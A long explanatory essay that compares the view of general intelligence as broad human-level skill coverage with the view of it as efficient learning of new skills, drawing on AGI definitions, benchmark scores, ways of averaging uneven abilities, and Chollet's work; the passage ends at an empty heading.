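# Is general intelligence a collection of skills or the ability to learn new ones?

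## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with intelligence as general as a person's. The phrase caught on as a contrast with narrow AI, such as a chess program that beats the world champion but can do nothing else. In the 1990s, a small group of researchers championed it. One of them, Ben Goertzel, told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that anyone who talked about building thinking machines in those years was considered a crank. Companies have since made AGI their stated goal, but nobody has settled what "general" means. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the AGI Society, points out that executives of OpenAI and Nvidia gave no definition or test when they said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived.

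People can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026), both sides of the argument that followed largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether that amounted to AGI.

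The disagreement shows up when we compare an average adult with no medical training to a language model that answers nursing exam questions well. The adult cannot do a nurse's job, but she could learn it with a few years of courses and supervised shifts. A few weeks on a new ward would then teach her things that aren't in any textbook, such as which doctor wants a call about a fever at three in the morning and which of two nearly identical forms the pharmacy reads. Suppose the model cannot learn such routines and makes the same mistake on its hundredth shift as on its first. (This example covers only planning and paperwork, since a program without a body cannot do the physical work.) It is unclear which of the two can nurse, partly because "can" covers both having a skill and being able to acquire it.

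On the coverage view, general intelligence is having enough skills at a human level, where a skill is the ability to do a given kind of task at a given level. Its supporters list human skills and ask what share of them a system has. That share is the system's coverage. By this measure, the model already has many nursing skills while the adult has almost none, and the ward's routines are one gap in the model's skills to weigh against everything else it can do.

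On the learning view, general intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently. Efficiency here means how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience, allowing for its priors (whatever it already knew or had built in). The adult in the example has this ability and the model lacks it. No list of finished skills could make up the difference, because the model's makers might have put in each one separately.

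Supporters of the emergence view hold that training a model on enough varied skills causes it to develop the ability to learn new ones. On this view, a model with experience of hundreds of jobs would eventually cope with an unfamiliar hospital ward.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, took the learning side in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. "A human being is not an AGI," he said, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning, which means learning new things over a long time without losing the old ones. He described the machine he has in mind as a very bright and eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. His remark is an objection to one version of the coverage view, in which an AGI must be able to do every job, since no person meets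 that standard. It is a much weaker objection to a version that requires an AGI to do only what one ordinary adult can do.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google comes closer to the emergence view. He told Musser that predicting the next word of a text is a special task because doing it well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, and that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected in the same article that a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the entire internet first. Bach's objection is about how much data the training took rather than the capacity it produced, which was Agüera y Arcas's point.

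### How a current model comes by its abilities

Whether the hundredth shift can go better than the first depends on how developers build and run a model. A language model is essentially a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a program feeds the model the beginning of a passage and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be a piece of a word). The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, so it is about 0.7 for a probability of one in two and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of words. Knowledge about nursing builds up in the weights without anyone explaining nursing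 to the model, because a model that has learned which drugs lower blood pressure can better predict a text about nursing. As Sutskever told Patel, more pretraining made a model better at everything, more or less uniformly, and this is why pretraining looked like a way to reach AGI.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards comes later, and trains the model by trial and error on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts at a mathematics problem or a piece of code, and a checker compares each answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. Developers also add other stages, such as training on example answers and on people's ratings. Automatic checking directly improves performance only on tasks for which somebody can write a checker, and nobody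 has one for judging whether a nurse handled a frightened relative well. How far the gains spread beyond checkable tasks matters a good deal to the emergence view.

The developer then normally freezes the weights and puts the model to use. During a session, the model works from its context, which is the text and other input available to it. The context disappears after the session unless something saves it. The software around the model, called its harness, assembles the context, carries out the actions that the model's output calls for, and can store notes for later sessions.

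### Weights, context and notes

A model can learn in its weights, in its context or in saved notes. Much confusion comes from people saying that a model can or cannot learn without specifying which they mean.

Changes to a model's weights last, so every later session benefits from them. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) lists the drawbacks: the need for training infrastructure, the risk that new training erases old abilities, and the need to repeat safety evaluations after each update. For these reasons, most organisations that deploy a model don't change its weights.

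In-context learning is immediate and needs few resources. A model given ten completed handover sheets from the ward will probably fill in the eleventh in the same style, without any change to its weights. However, it will no longer have those sheets when a new session starts.

Notes sit between the two. The harness saves a lesson as text and puts it back into the context when it seems relevant. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) says notes have an advantage over weights because people can read them, correct them and pass them to a different agent. But it also says that most systems keep one growing file or a flat pile of entries, so the model has to process more and more mixed material with every query.

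The nearest real counterpart to the ward is probably an experiment by Tablan and colleagues. They used a benchmark that simulates customer service at a bank with its own rules. The agent isn't given the rules in advance and has to find them in about 700 policy documents while it deals with a simulated customer. It succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers, whose company makes the memory system under test, ran each of 97 tasks four times, starting from an empty store of notes. After a failed attempt, the agent was shown the correct sequence of actions once and wrote down a single rule of the form "when this happens, do that". Averaged over the four attempts, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had a success rate of 39.7% with notes and 24.8% without them. Corrections raised Mistral Large's success rate to 2.6 times the baseline, and even telling it only whether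 it was right or wrong raised the rate to 1.6 times. Each model also did better when it read the other's notes.

So a system with frozen weights can improve on the job. I think it is less clear from the figures how similar this is to a nurse's improvement. The four attempts repeat the same tasks, so an agent can do well by writing down the right answer and finding it again, whereas a nurse who has learned the routines of one ward usually finds the next ward easier. It is also debatable whether notes count as the system's own learning. People keep notebooks too, but to supplement a memory that changes with every shift.

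### Learning without labels and learning on one's own

People often call pretraining unsupervised, which is accurate in the sense that nobody labels the data, because the next word of the text serves as the answer. This is easily confused with a different claim, that the model learns by itself.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, set out what each kind of training needs. A system that learns from observation needs a source of data and a rule that turns each raw sample into an input and a target. For a language model, the source is a collection of text, and the rule cuts a passage short and makes the next word the target. A system that learns from action tries to maximise its total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less, so it needs a reward function. Engineers currently supply all of these by collecting and filtering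 the text, setting the task and writing the reward function. A toddler with a new toy has nobody to do this for her. She may poke at it, copy another child, follow an adult's instructions or imagine what else it could do, and she switches between these as she likes. Learning on one's own, in this sense, means that the learner also chooses what to study and judges whether it has succeeded. This is hardest with unstructured data, meaning raw text, video or experience that nobody has labelled, scored or arranged for teaching.

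Dupoux and colleagues also say that AI models, once deployed, learn "essentially nothing". This fairly describes a model with frozen weights, but it is too strong for a system that keeps notes. The contrast with people is also somewhat overstated. A nursing student follows a curriculum that other people arranged, and examiners mark her work. But she notices for herself that she is weak on drug interactions and goes back to that chapter. Later, on a ward with no examiner, she can tell a good shift from a bad one.

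### The jagged frontier

Models produced by this process have uneven abilities, and the unevenness does not match human ideas of what is hard. This is usually called the jagged frontier, a term from a 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave consulting tasks to 758 employees of Boston Consulting Group, some with access to GPT-4 and some without. On 18 tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it completed 12.2% more of the work and worked about 25% faster.

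The researchers also picked a task they expected GPT-4 to fail, a brand strategy case in which the spreadsheet suggested one answer and remarks buried in interview notes suggested another. Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) reports that 84.5% of consultants without AI got it right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. The limits of a 2023 model are now out of date, but it is still relevant that experienced professionals could not tell which tasks fell within them.

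Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured people working with AI, but later writers, including some of the same team, apply the phrase to the AI alone. Ethan Mollick, a co-author, did so in *On Jagged AGI* (2025), where he described a riddle in which a boy arrives at a hospital after a car accident, the surgeon says, "I can operate on this boy!", and the solver must say how this is possible. Nothing needs explaining, but OpenAI's model o3 answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother, which is the solution to a famous older riddle in which the surgeon refuses to operate. The same model could produce a business plan and a working website from one vague request. Mollick suggested the term "Jagged AGI" for systems like it, which are superhuman in enough areas to change how people work but unreliable enough that it often takes human expertise to know where to trust them.

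Someone who holds the coverage view can treat each such failure as a gap that further training may fill. On the learning view, the failures are more likely to be symptoms of something more basic that is missing. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) leans toward the learning view. It presumes, but does not yet establish, that weak self-monitoring and difficulty in updating knowledge lie behind much of the jaggedness in AI. A student who gets a D on a midterm, notices the problem and works harder is using self-monitoring.

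*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports a small experiment that bears on the emergence view. A network had to predict the next board in a series. The next board depended on a sum the network could compute from the current board and on what had happened earlier. In learning to predict, the network learned to compute the sums only unevenly, and this explained part of its errors in prediction. This is a toy task, and a large model may behave differently. Still, training on the whole skill did not make the network reliable at its parts, and one would want the parts to be reliable when carrying them over to a new task.

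### Fluid and crystallized intelligence

In 1943, the psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced two terms that seem to fit this dispute well. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems, such as finding the rule behind an unfamiliar series of shapes. Crystallized intelligence is the ability to use acquired knowledge, for example to explain a word or recall the safe dose of a drug.

The coverage view corresponds only loosely to crystallized intelligence, and the learning view only loosely to fluid intelligence. A list of human skills can include solving new puzzles, which is what fluid intelligence tests measure. Learning also involves memory that those tests don't require. Their puzzles take a few minutes each and leave nothing to remember, while a hospital ward's routines take weeks to learn and have to be remembered from one day to the next. A system could be very good at solving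 new problems and poor at retaining what it had worked out.

### A dispute about a word and about facts

Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Researchers have defined it by skills and by the ability to learn, and both kinds of definition can include the words "human-level". Aguilera Briones sorted the main definitions by what each counts as an achievement, then checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim holds under definitions based on task performance but not under those based on acquiring skills. Under economic definitions, it can't be judged without evidence that the systems replace paid labour. Aguilera Briones alone chose and scored the definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are dated. The finding that the same evidence can support opposite answers under different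 definitions is more durable.

People also confuse generality with level of ability. Agüera y Arcas remarked that many now use "AGI" to mean a machine far more capable than any human. Musser separates the two by noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas goes further and holds that AGI arrived when models began to have language.

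People who agree on a definition may still disagree about facts. The emergence view is a prediction, rather than a definition, that the ability to learn grows as training broadens. It could turn out false whatever anyone means by AGI. Two other factual questions are how many shifts a model needs before it stops repeating a mistake and whether anything it learned on one hospital ward helps it on the next.

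## The view that general intelligence is enough skills at a human level

Supporters of the coverage view care first about what AI does to the world. A program that reads chest scans as well as a radiologist changes what a hospital can offer, whether it learned from ten scans or ten million. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argue that a definition of AGI should specify what a machine can do and leave open how it does it. They say capability is easier to measure than whether a machine thinks, and matters more for judging its effects. They also take the success of language models, which don't learn as people do, as a sign that AGI need not work like a brain.

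People's skills are uneven too. A good surgeon may be unable to draft a contract or tune a piano, and nobody concludes that she lacks general intelligence, so it seems unfair to deny that a machine has it because of similar gaps. The learning side will answer that the surgeon could learn to draft a contract. The coverage side can accept this and reply that it makes little difference to a client who needs a contract today.

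Copying also makes a skill worth more in a machine than in a person. A developer who trains a model to read an unfamiliar hospital monitor can give that skill to every copy, because the model's weights are a file, whereas teaching a nurse to read it gives the hospital only one nurse who can. If the training costs a million dollars and a million copies use the result, the skill costs a dollar a copy. On this argument, a model can learn very inefficiently by human standards and still supply the skill cheaply, because the developer pays for the training only once.

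Finally, skills can be combined to do new tasks. Someone who can read a lease, calculate interest and write a firm but polite letter can dispute a deduction from her deposit without having practised it. A system with a few hundred skills might handle many thousands of tasks that nobody trained it on.

### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans ...". Under this definition, the skills that count are the ones people pay for. In the early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd takes this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job.

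Morris and colleagues like that this definition ignores how a system works and offers a possible measure. They object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price, and that a system has to be in use before it produces economic value. A program that could do all of a pharmacist's work would produce none in a country that legally barred it from doing so. They think showing that a system can do the work should be enough.

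Another difficulty is that the set of economically valuable tasks changes over time. Once software does a task almost for free, people pay little for it, so it makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, expect advanced AI to change the economic value of tasks profoundly. A system that can do most of the paid work of 2018, when OpenAI published the charter, could cover a much smaller share of paid work by the time it is finished.

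Economic value can also come from something quite narrow. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They treat whether a system can replace workers as a separate question from whether it is an AGI.

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind, rate a system on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the top level as outperforming every human. A system must reach a level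 on most cognitive tasks to count as an AGI at that level. The ability to do physical tasks adds to its generality but isn't required.

In September 2023, the researchers rated the best language models "Emerging". Those models were already "Competent" at short essays and simple code, but not at most other tasks. The researchers placed OpenAI's definition of AGI at about the "Virtuoso" level, and thought "Competent" came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by the term.

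The percentiles refer to adults who already have the skill in question, so the system is compared with the median translator in translation and the median programmer in programming. An ordinary person would fail this test, since she is below the median in both and has never tried most of the other skills. Todd defends the comparison on the ground that employers hire people who specialise in the job, rather than people at random. That is a good reason if the aim is to predict how AI will affect employment, but an account of what makes intelligence general is awkward if no actual person would qualify. Ilya Sutskever made more or less this complaint when he said that a human being is not an AGI.

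*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different criticism, from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel. They object that the scheme has five grades of performance but only two of generality, "narrow" and "general". Their alternative has five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent has mastered.

### Ten domains from psychology

Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most detailed version of the coverage view. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its proficiency in them. Unlike the DeepMind researchers, they require only the abilities that one such adult commonly has, not the combined skills of all specialists.

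*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of skills from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the leading model of human mental abilities. The theory grew out of Raymond Cattell's distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence, which John Horn extended to further abilities. John Carroll surveyed decades of test results in a 1993 book, and Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, later merged Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's. The theory has three layers. The top layer is a single general factor, called *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing, and the bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow ones, such as finding the rule behind a set of examples. Psychologists found these groupings with factor analysis, which looks for tests on which the same people tend to do well. Since the late 1990s, the publishers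 of almost all the major individually administered intelligence tests have moved toward this model.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten domains to McGrew's 16 broad abilities and finds that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. Each of the ten domains is worth ten points, and a system that scores 100 counts as an AGI. Hendrycks's team divided each domain into smaller abilities worth one to six points and published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025).

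| Domain (10 points each) | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, reading other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
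| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The two models' scores differ by 30 points. Ten of those points came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked altogether, and another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning. None came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. In retrieval, both models scored zero out of four for not making things up.

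The published scores stop at GPT-5. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, still used the 2025 figures. The 57 is therefore an old model's score. The scale also stops at the human level. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so later progress in that subject cannot raise the total.

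Aguilera Briones sees an advantage in a list that psychologists drew up before anyone was arguing about AGI, because nobody can trim it afterwards to suit a favoured system. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose the test questions and weights with AI in mind. They describe tasks and give examples rather than supplying a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, and they accept that graders may reach different totals. This approach makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the exact questions, but it also makes the scores hard to reproduce.

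A test of a human ability may not measure the same ability in a machine. Asking people to repeat a long string of digits backwards is useful because those who can do it can usually also hold several steps of an argument in mind. A model might be able to do one without the other. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) cites a study that ranked language models by their scores on human psychological tests and again by their behaviour on matching practical tasks. The two rankings didn't agree, and for sexism and racism they ran in opposite directions. Those are attitudes rather than abilities, so the result doesn't show that scores in the ten domains are misleading, but using a domain score to predict how a model will do at work still requires evidence that it can.

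*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), co-written by Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, assesses how large an advance is needed in each domain where GPT-5 lost points. To Khoja and Hiscott, most of these advances looked like ordinary engineering. On part of a spatial reasoning test, for example, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. Some apparent failures of reasoning may really be failures of visual perception. Models did much worse on a set of visual puzzles when an engineer enlarged the puzzles without changing their logic, and they did better on an IQ test of visual patterns when they received a description in words. Only memory storage seemed to need a breakthrough, about as large as the one behind the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above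 95 at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030.

### Learning as one entry among ten

Hendrycks and colleagues describe long-term memory storage as the ability to continually learn new information. A tester might ask the system to name somebody it met yesterday, or to format a balance sheet to a standard agreed earlier in the week. Two smaller entries under on-the-spot reasoning are also close to learning. Induction, worth four points, is finding the rule behind a set of examples. Adaptation, worth one, is working out an unstated sorting rule when the only feedback is whether each answer was right. These two and memory storage make up 15 of the 100 points, and GPT-5 earned two of the 15.

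There is a reasonable case for treating learning as one ability among others. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage, so a system can have the first without the second. People who lose the ability to form new memories after a brain injury may still talk, calculate and reason. A model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, so it doesn't need to learn during use to have the other nine abilities.

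It does need to learn on the job to gain any ability its developers didn't provide. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to recognize this. They call memory storage perhaps the most significant bottleneck, and warn that a system with a total of 90 and a zero in this domain would have a kind of "amnesia" that severely limited what it could do, so they recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total. But if a zero in memory storage can limit a system that much despite full marks in the other nine domains, ten points seems too low a weight for it. They admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. The threshold in Khoja's forecast addresses the problem indirectly, since a system can't score above 95 without earning more than half of the points for memory storage.

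Google DeepMind's researchers give learning more weight. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) make learning one of ten faculties, alongside perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They separate learning from memory, so a system that recalls old facts but can't update them has a learning failure, while one that learns something and then loses it has a memory failure. They also don't average across the faculties, so excellent reasoning can't make up for poor learning. On this version of the coverage view, the ability to learn is necessary for matching human generality but isn't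 enough. That leaves a much smaller disagreement with the learning view, mostly about whether the other nine faculties are also necessary.

The score for learning also depends on what is being tested. Tablan and colleagues' customer service agents got better at their tasks with saved notes, while the weights of the underlying model stayed the same. Hendrycks and colleagues class long contexts and searches through stored documents as "capability contortions", which use one strength to make up for a missing ability. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the weights. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. An assistant that keeps good notes could score zero for memory storage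 under Hendrycks and colleagues' approach and respectably under Burnell and colleagues' approach.

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) thinks that counting skills is the wrong way to judge general intelligence, even when the count is high. He accepts that ever larger models have succeeded in covering a wide range of skills, but calls the result "broader narrow intelligence", because each model keeps a fixed structure and people still have to choose prompts and training settings for every new use. By his standard, a fully adaptive system would need no settings chosen by people. This is probably too strict, since human pupils also depend on other people to choose their textbooks.

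### How to combine uneven scores

People often say that a model exceeds the average human, but whether this is true can depend on how the scores are combined. Suppose a model scores 90 in eight domains, 50 in another and 5 in the last, while a person scores 65 in all ten. The model's arithmetic mean (the sum divided by ten) is 77.5, its geometric mean (the tenth root of the product) is about 63.6, its harmonic mean (ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals) is about 32.4, and its minimum is 5. The person gets 65 by every method because the ten scores are equal. The model is therefore well ahead on the arithmetic mean, slightly behind on the geometric mean, and far behind on the harmonic mean and the minimum.

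Each method fits a different idea of how abilities work together. The arithmetic mean suits an office where ten people do unrelated jobs and the manager adds up their output. The harmonic mean suits a job that passes through ten equal stages, one for each domain, if we read the scores as speeds. The whole job would then go at a speed of 32.4, and the stage where the model scores 5 would take nearly two thirds of the time. The minimum suits a job where the weakest ability limits the whole result. Real work includes all of these. A tax return may not need either of the two weak domains, whereas managing a building site for a month probably depends on both.

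Other rules count the domains in which the model is ahead. If the median skilled adult would score 65 in every domain, the model passes a test like that of Morris and colleagues, which requires matching the median only on most tasks. It fails if it has to match the median in every domain, and Burnell and colleagues say that a system that lags behind humans in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. Most people would also fail to match the median in every faculty. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. People who are good at one tend to be good at others, so the true share is larger, though still well under half.

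Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to avoid choosing a single method. The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means belong to a family governed by an exponent *p*. Each mean is calculated by raising every score to the power *p*, taking the ordinary average, and raising that average to the power 1/*p*. The result is the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. Lowering *p* makes a weak score pull the result down more, and as *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati's coherence measure is the average of the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. In the example above, the model scores about 60, below the person's 65.

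Fourati applied the measure to the published domain scores, using a total of 58 for GPT-5 instead of 57. GPT-4's score fell from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 to 24. He concludes that the arithmetic mean overstates how close these models were to AGI. He supports this by noting that the lower scores are closer to the models' results on two hard reasoning tests. GPT-4 scored roughly 6% on one, and two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on the other. This is weak support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human ability are different quantities that need not match.

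The measure is also very sensitive to zeros, since a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny constant, and GPT-5's geometric mean of 16 depends heavily on the size of that constant. With a floor of one point in a hundred, it would have been about 39. He also considers a hypothetical successor that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30 out of 100 in memory storage instead of zero. On the published scores, the arithmetic mean rises from 57 to 60, while the coherence measure rises from 24 to about 54. Most of the increase in the coherence measure therefore comes from how the formula treats an exact zero.

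The formula also treats a zero the same way in every domain. An educated deaf adult who scored 90 in nine domains and zero in auditory processing would have an arithmetic mean of 81 and a geometric mean of zero. Nobody would say that she lacks general intelligence. If a zero in memory storage is more serious than a zero in auditory processing, the reason has to be what memory does for the other abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues begin to explain this when they say that a system without memory storage has to relearn its context in every interaction.

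Dividing abilities more finely produces more zero scores. When Fourati also took geometric means of the narrower abilities within each domain, GPT-5's auditory processing score fell from about 60 to nearly zero because the model had no points for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. Many people would score close to zero on something if the list of abilities were long enough, so a stricter average still requires deciding which abilities are essential.

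### Jaggedness profiles

In their 2026 paper on jaggedness, Morris and colleagues propose measuring a model's level of ability separately from its unevenness. For each task, they subtract the average human score from the model's score and divide the difference by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely people vary. The result is the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human average. They suggest capping it at three in either direction, so that one vastly superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the rest. The set of results is the model's jaggedness profile. Its standard deviation is the jaggedness index, which is zero for a model that is the same distance above, or the same distance below, the human average on every task.

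The researchers used two tasks, only to illustrate the method. On a mathematics competition, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human average of 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5). On a set of visual puzzles, it solved 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2% (standard deviation 22.8). The average of the two results was 0.49, and the jaggedness index was 1.50. The newer Gemini 3 Pro had an average of 1.38 and an index of 0.91, so by this measure it was both better and more consistent across the tasks. Two tasks are far too few to describe a model, and both models are now old.

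The index measures how unlike people a model is. The researchers accept that people are jagged too, so they count a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of the human average. The result depends heavily on which humans supply that average. In the example, the competition figures come from students who qualified for the competition. Against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics would probably reach the cap of three, and its jaggedness index would rise from 1.50 to about 2 with no change in the model.

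In the same paper, they describe AGI as a floor of general capability with spikes above it. They expect that a jagged system could transform some industries long before its floor reached the human level. This fits the coverage side's premise that what a system can do is what counts. It also means that much of what people want to know about AI's effects doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

### Whether the list of skills is finite

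All of these measures depend on someone choosing a list of skills. Morris and colleagues mention two lists that governments keep for job markets: the American database O\*NET, with 232 work activities, and the European Commission's ESCO, with about 14,000 skills. A list as long as ESCO is hard to test or interpret, and the researchers admit that a shorter selection may not rest on any clear principle. Both lists can also go out of date as AI changes what people learn and do at work. Psychologists' lists are shorter and more stable, but they include only what psychologists have found ways to test. Todd doubts that even 100 points on the ten domains would amount to AGI, because some of the missing abilities will be hard to benchmark.

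Combinations make the problem much larger. The 232 activities form 26,796 pairs, and 14,000 skills form almost 98 million pairs. If every combination were a separate skill, nobody could list them all or train a model on each.

The usual reply is that skills are reused. Calculating a drug dose takes the same arithmetic as scaling a recipe, so a nurse who can do one doesn't need separate arithmetic training for the other. If abilities combine freely, a system that has the component skills can also do the tasks that combine them. But how freely they combine is an open empirical question. Suppose a task has ten steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole task only about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% if it gets each step right 99% of the time. So a system can seem to match humans on every listed skill and still do badly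 at a job that uses many of them in sequence. Burnell and colleagues allow for this by separately testing problem solving and social cognition, which each require several other faculties to work together.

A second reply is that a machine needs only as much breadth as a person, and no person has 14,000 skills. This works well for a definition like the one from Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires the common abilities of one educated adult, but not for OpenAI's, which covers most paid work.

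Under that definition, general computer use may be the best hope of keeping the list of skills short. An accountant, a travel agent and a claims handler work with different programs, but all of them read a screen, type and click. A system that could operate any program as well as an office worker would have a skill that all three jobs require. Todd mentions the related idea of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that an employer could hire for almost any job done from home. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, is one test of how close models are to this. An accountant also needs to know accountancy, but most of that knowledge is in books that models have been trained on.

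Some skills aren't in books, such as a hospital ward's unwritten routines, which change when the staff do. A newly hired nurse doesn't know these routines on her first day, so defenders of the coverage view can say that a machine can match her without them. By her hundredth shift she knows them, though many would be useless on the next ward. No list of skills could include the routines of every ward, but it could include the ability to learn them. Hendrycks and colleagues have something close to this under memory storage, where a system has to remember corrections and apply them later without a reminder. Because that single entry replaces thousands of others, there is reason to doubt that it should count for the same ten points as auditory processing.

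## The view that general intelligence is the ability to learn new skills

Supporters of the learning view think the ability to learn a ward's routines is general intelligence, and that a learner uses it to pick up most of the other entries on the coverage view's long list.

Psychologists held versions of this view long before machine learning existed. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes one from H. Woodrow, "The capacity to acquire capacity". Witmer's *Intelligence?* (1922) calls intelligence the ability to solve a new problem. An earlier article, *On the Relation of Intelligence to Efficiency* (1915), describes two people who start out equally good at adding columns of figures and are still equal after the same amount of practice, though one had the best instruction available and the other had none. The article takes this as some reason to think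 the untaught person more competent, since part of the other's skill came from the teacher.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces the same idea through the history of AI. Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that a machine could learn much as a child does, and John McCarthy thought of AI as getting machines to do tasks they had never seen or been prepared for. Marvin Minsky defined AI in 1968 as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. His definition was more influential at first, and a machine could meet it with skills it already had, without learning new ones. Until the mid-1980s, AI textbooks often left out learning.

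### How to buy a skill

Chollet concludes that skill is good evidence of general ability in people but not in machines. A person who plays chess well had to learn how, and could probably have learned many other things instead. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a machine would also need something like general reasoning to play well. But in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by searching through possible moves, and neither the program nor the knowledge gained in building it was much use beyond similar board games.

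A developer can give a machine a skill without giving it any general ability, either by building in the solution or by supplying enough data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good move for each of a huge number of situations in a video game. In a new situation, it makes the move stored for the most similar old one. With unlimited data, this program could play any video game, although it can barely generalize. He also cites a real system, OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the game Dota 2 and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, within days people who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it. It also could play only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

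This lets Chollet answer the common complaint that sceptics stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. He thinks they were wrong to treat it as a sign in the first place, because no single task shows intelligence in a machine unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks. His answer is fair only if he can say beforehand what would count as intelligence, which is the purpose of his formula.

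### Chollet's formula

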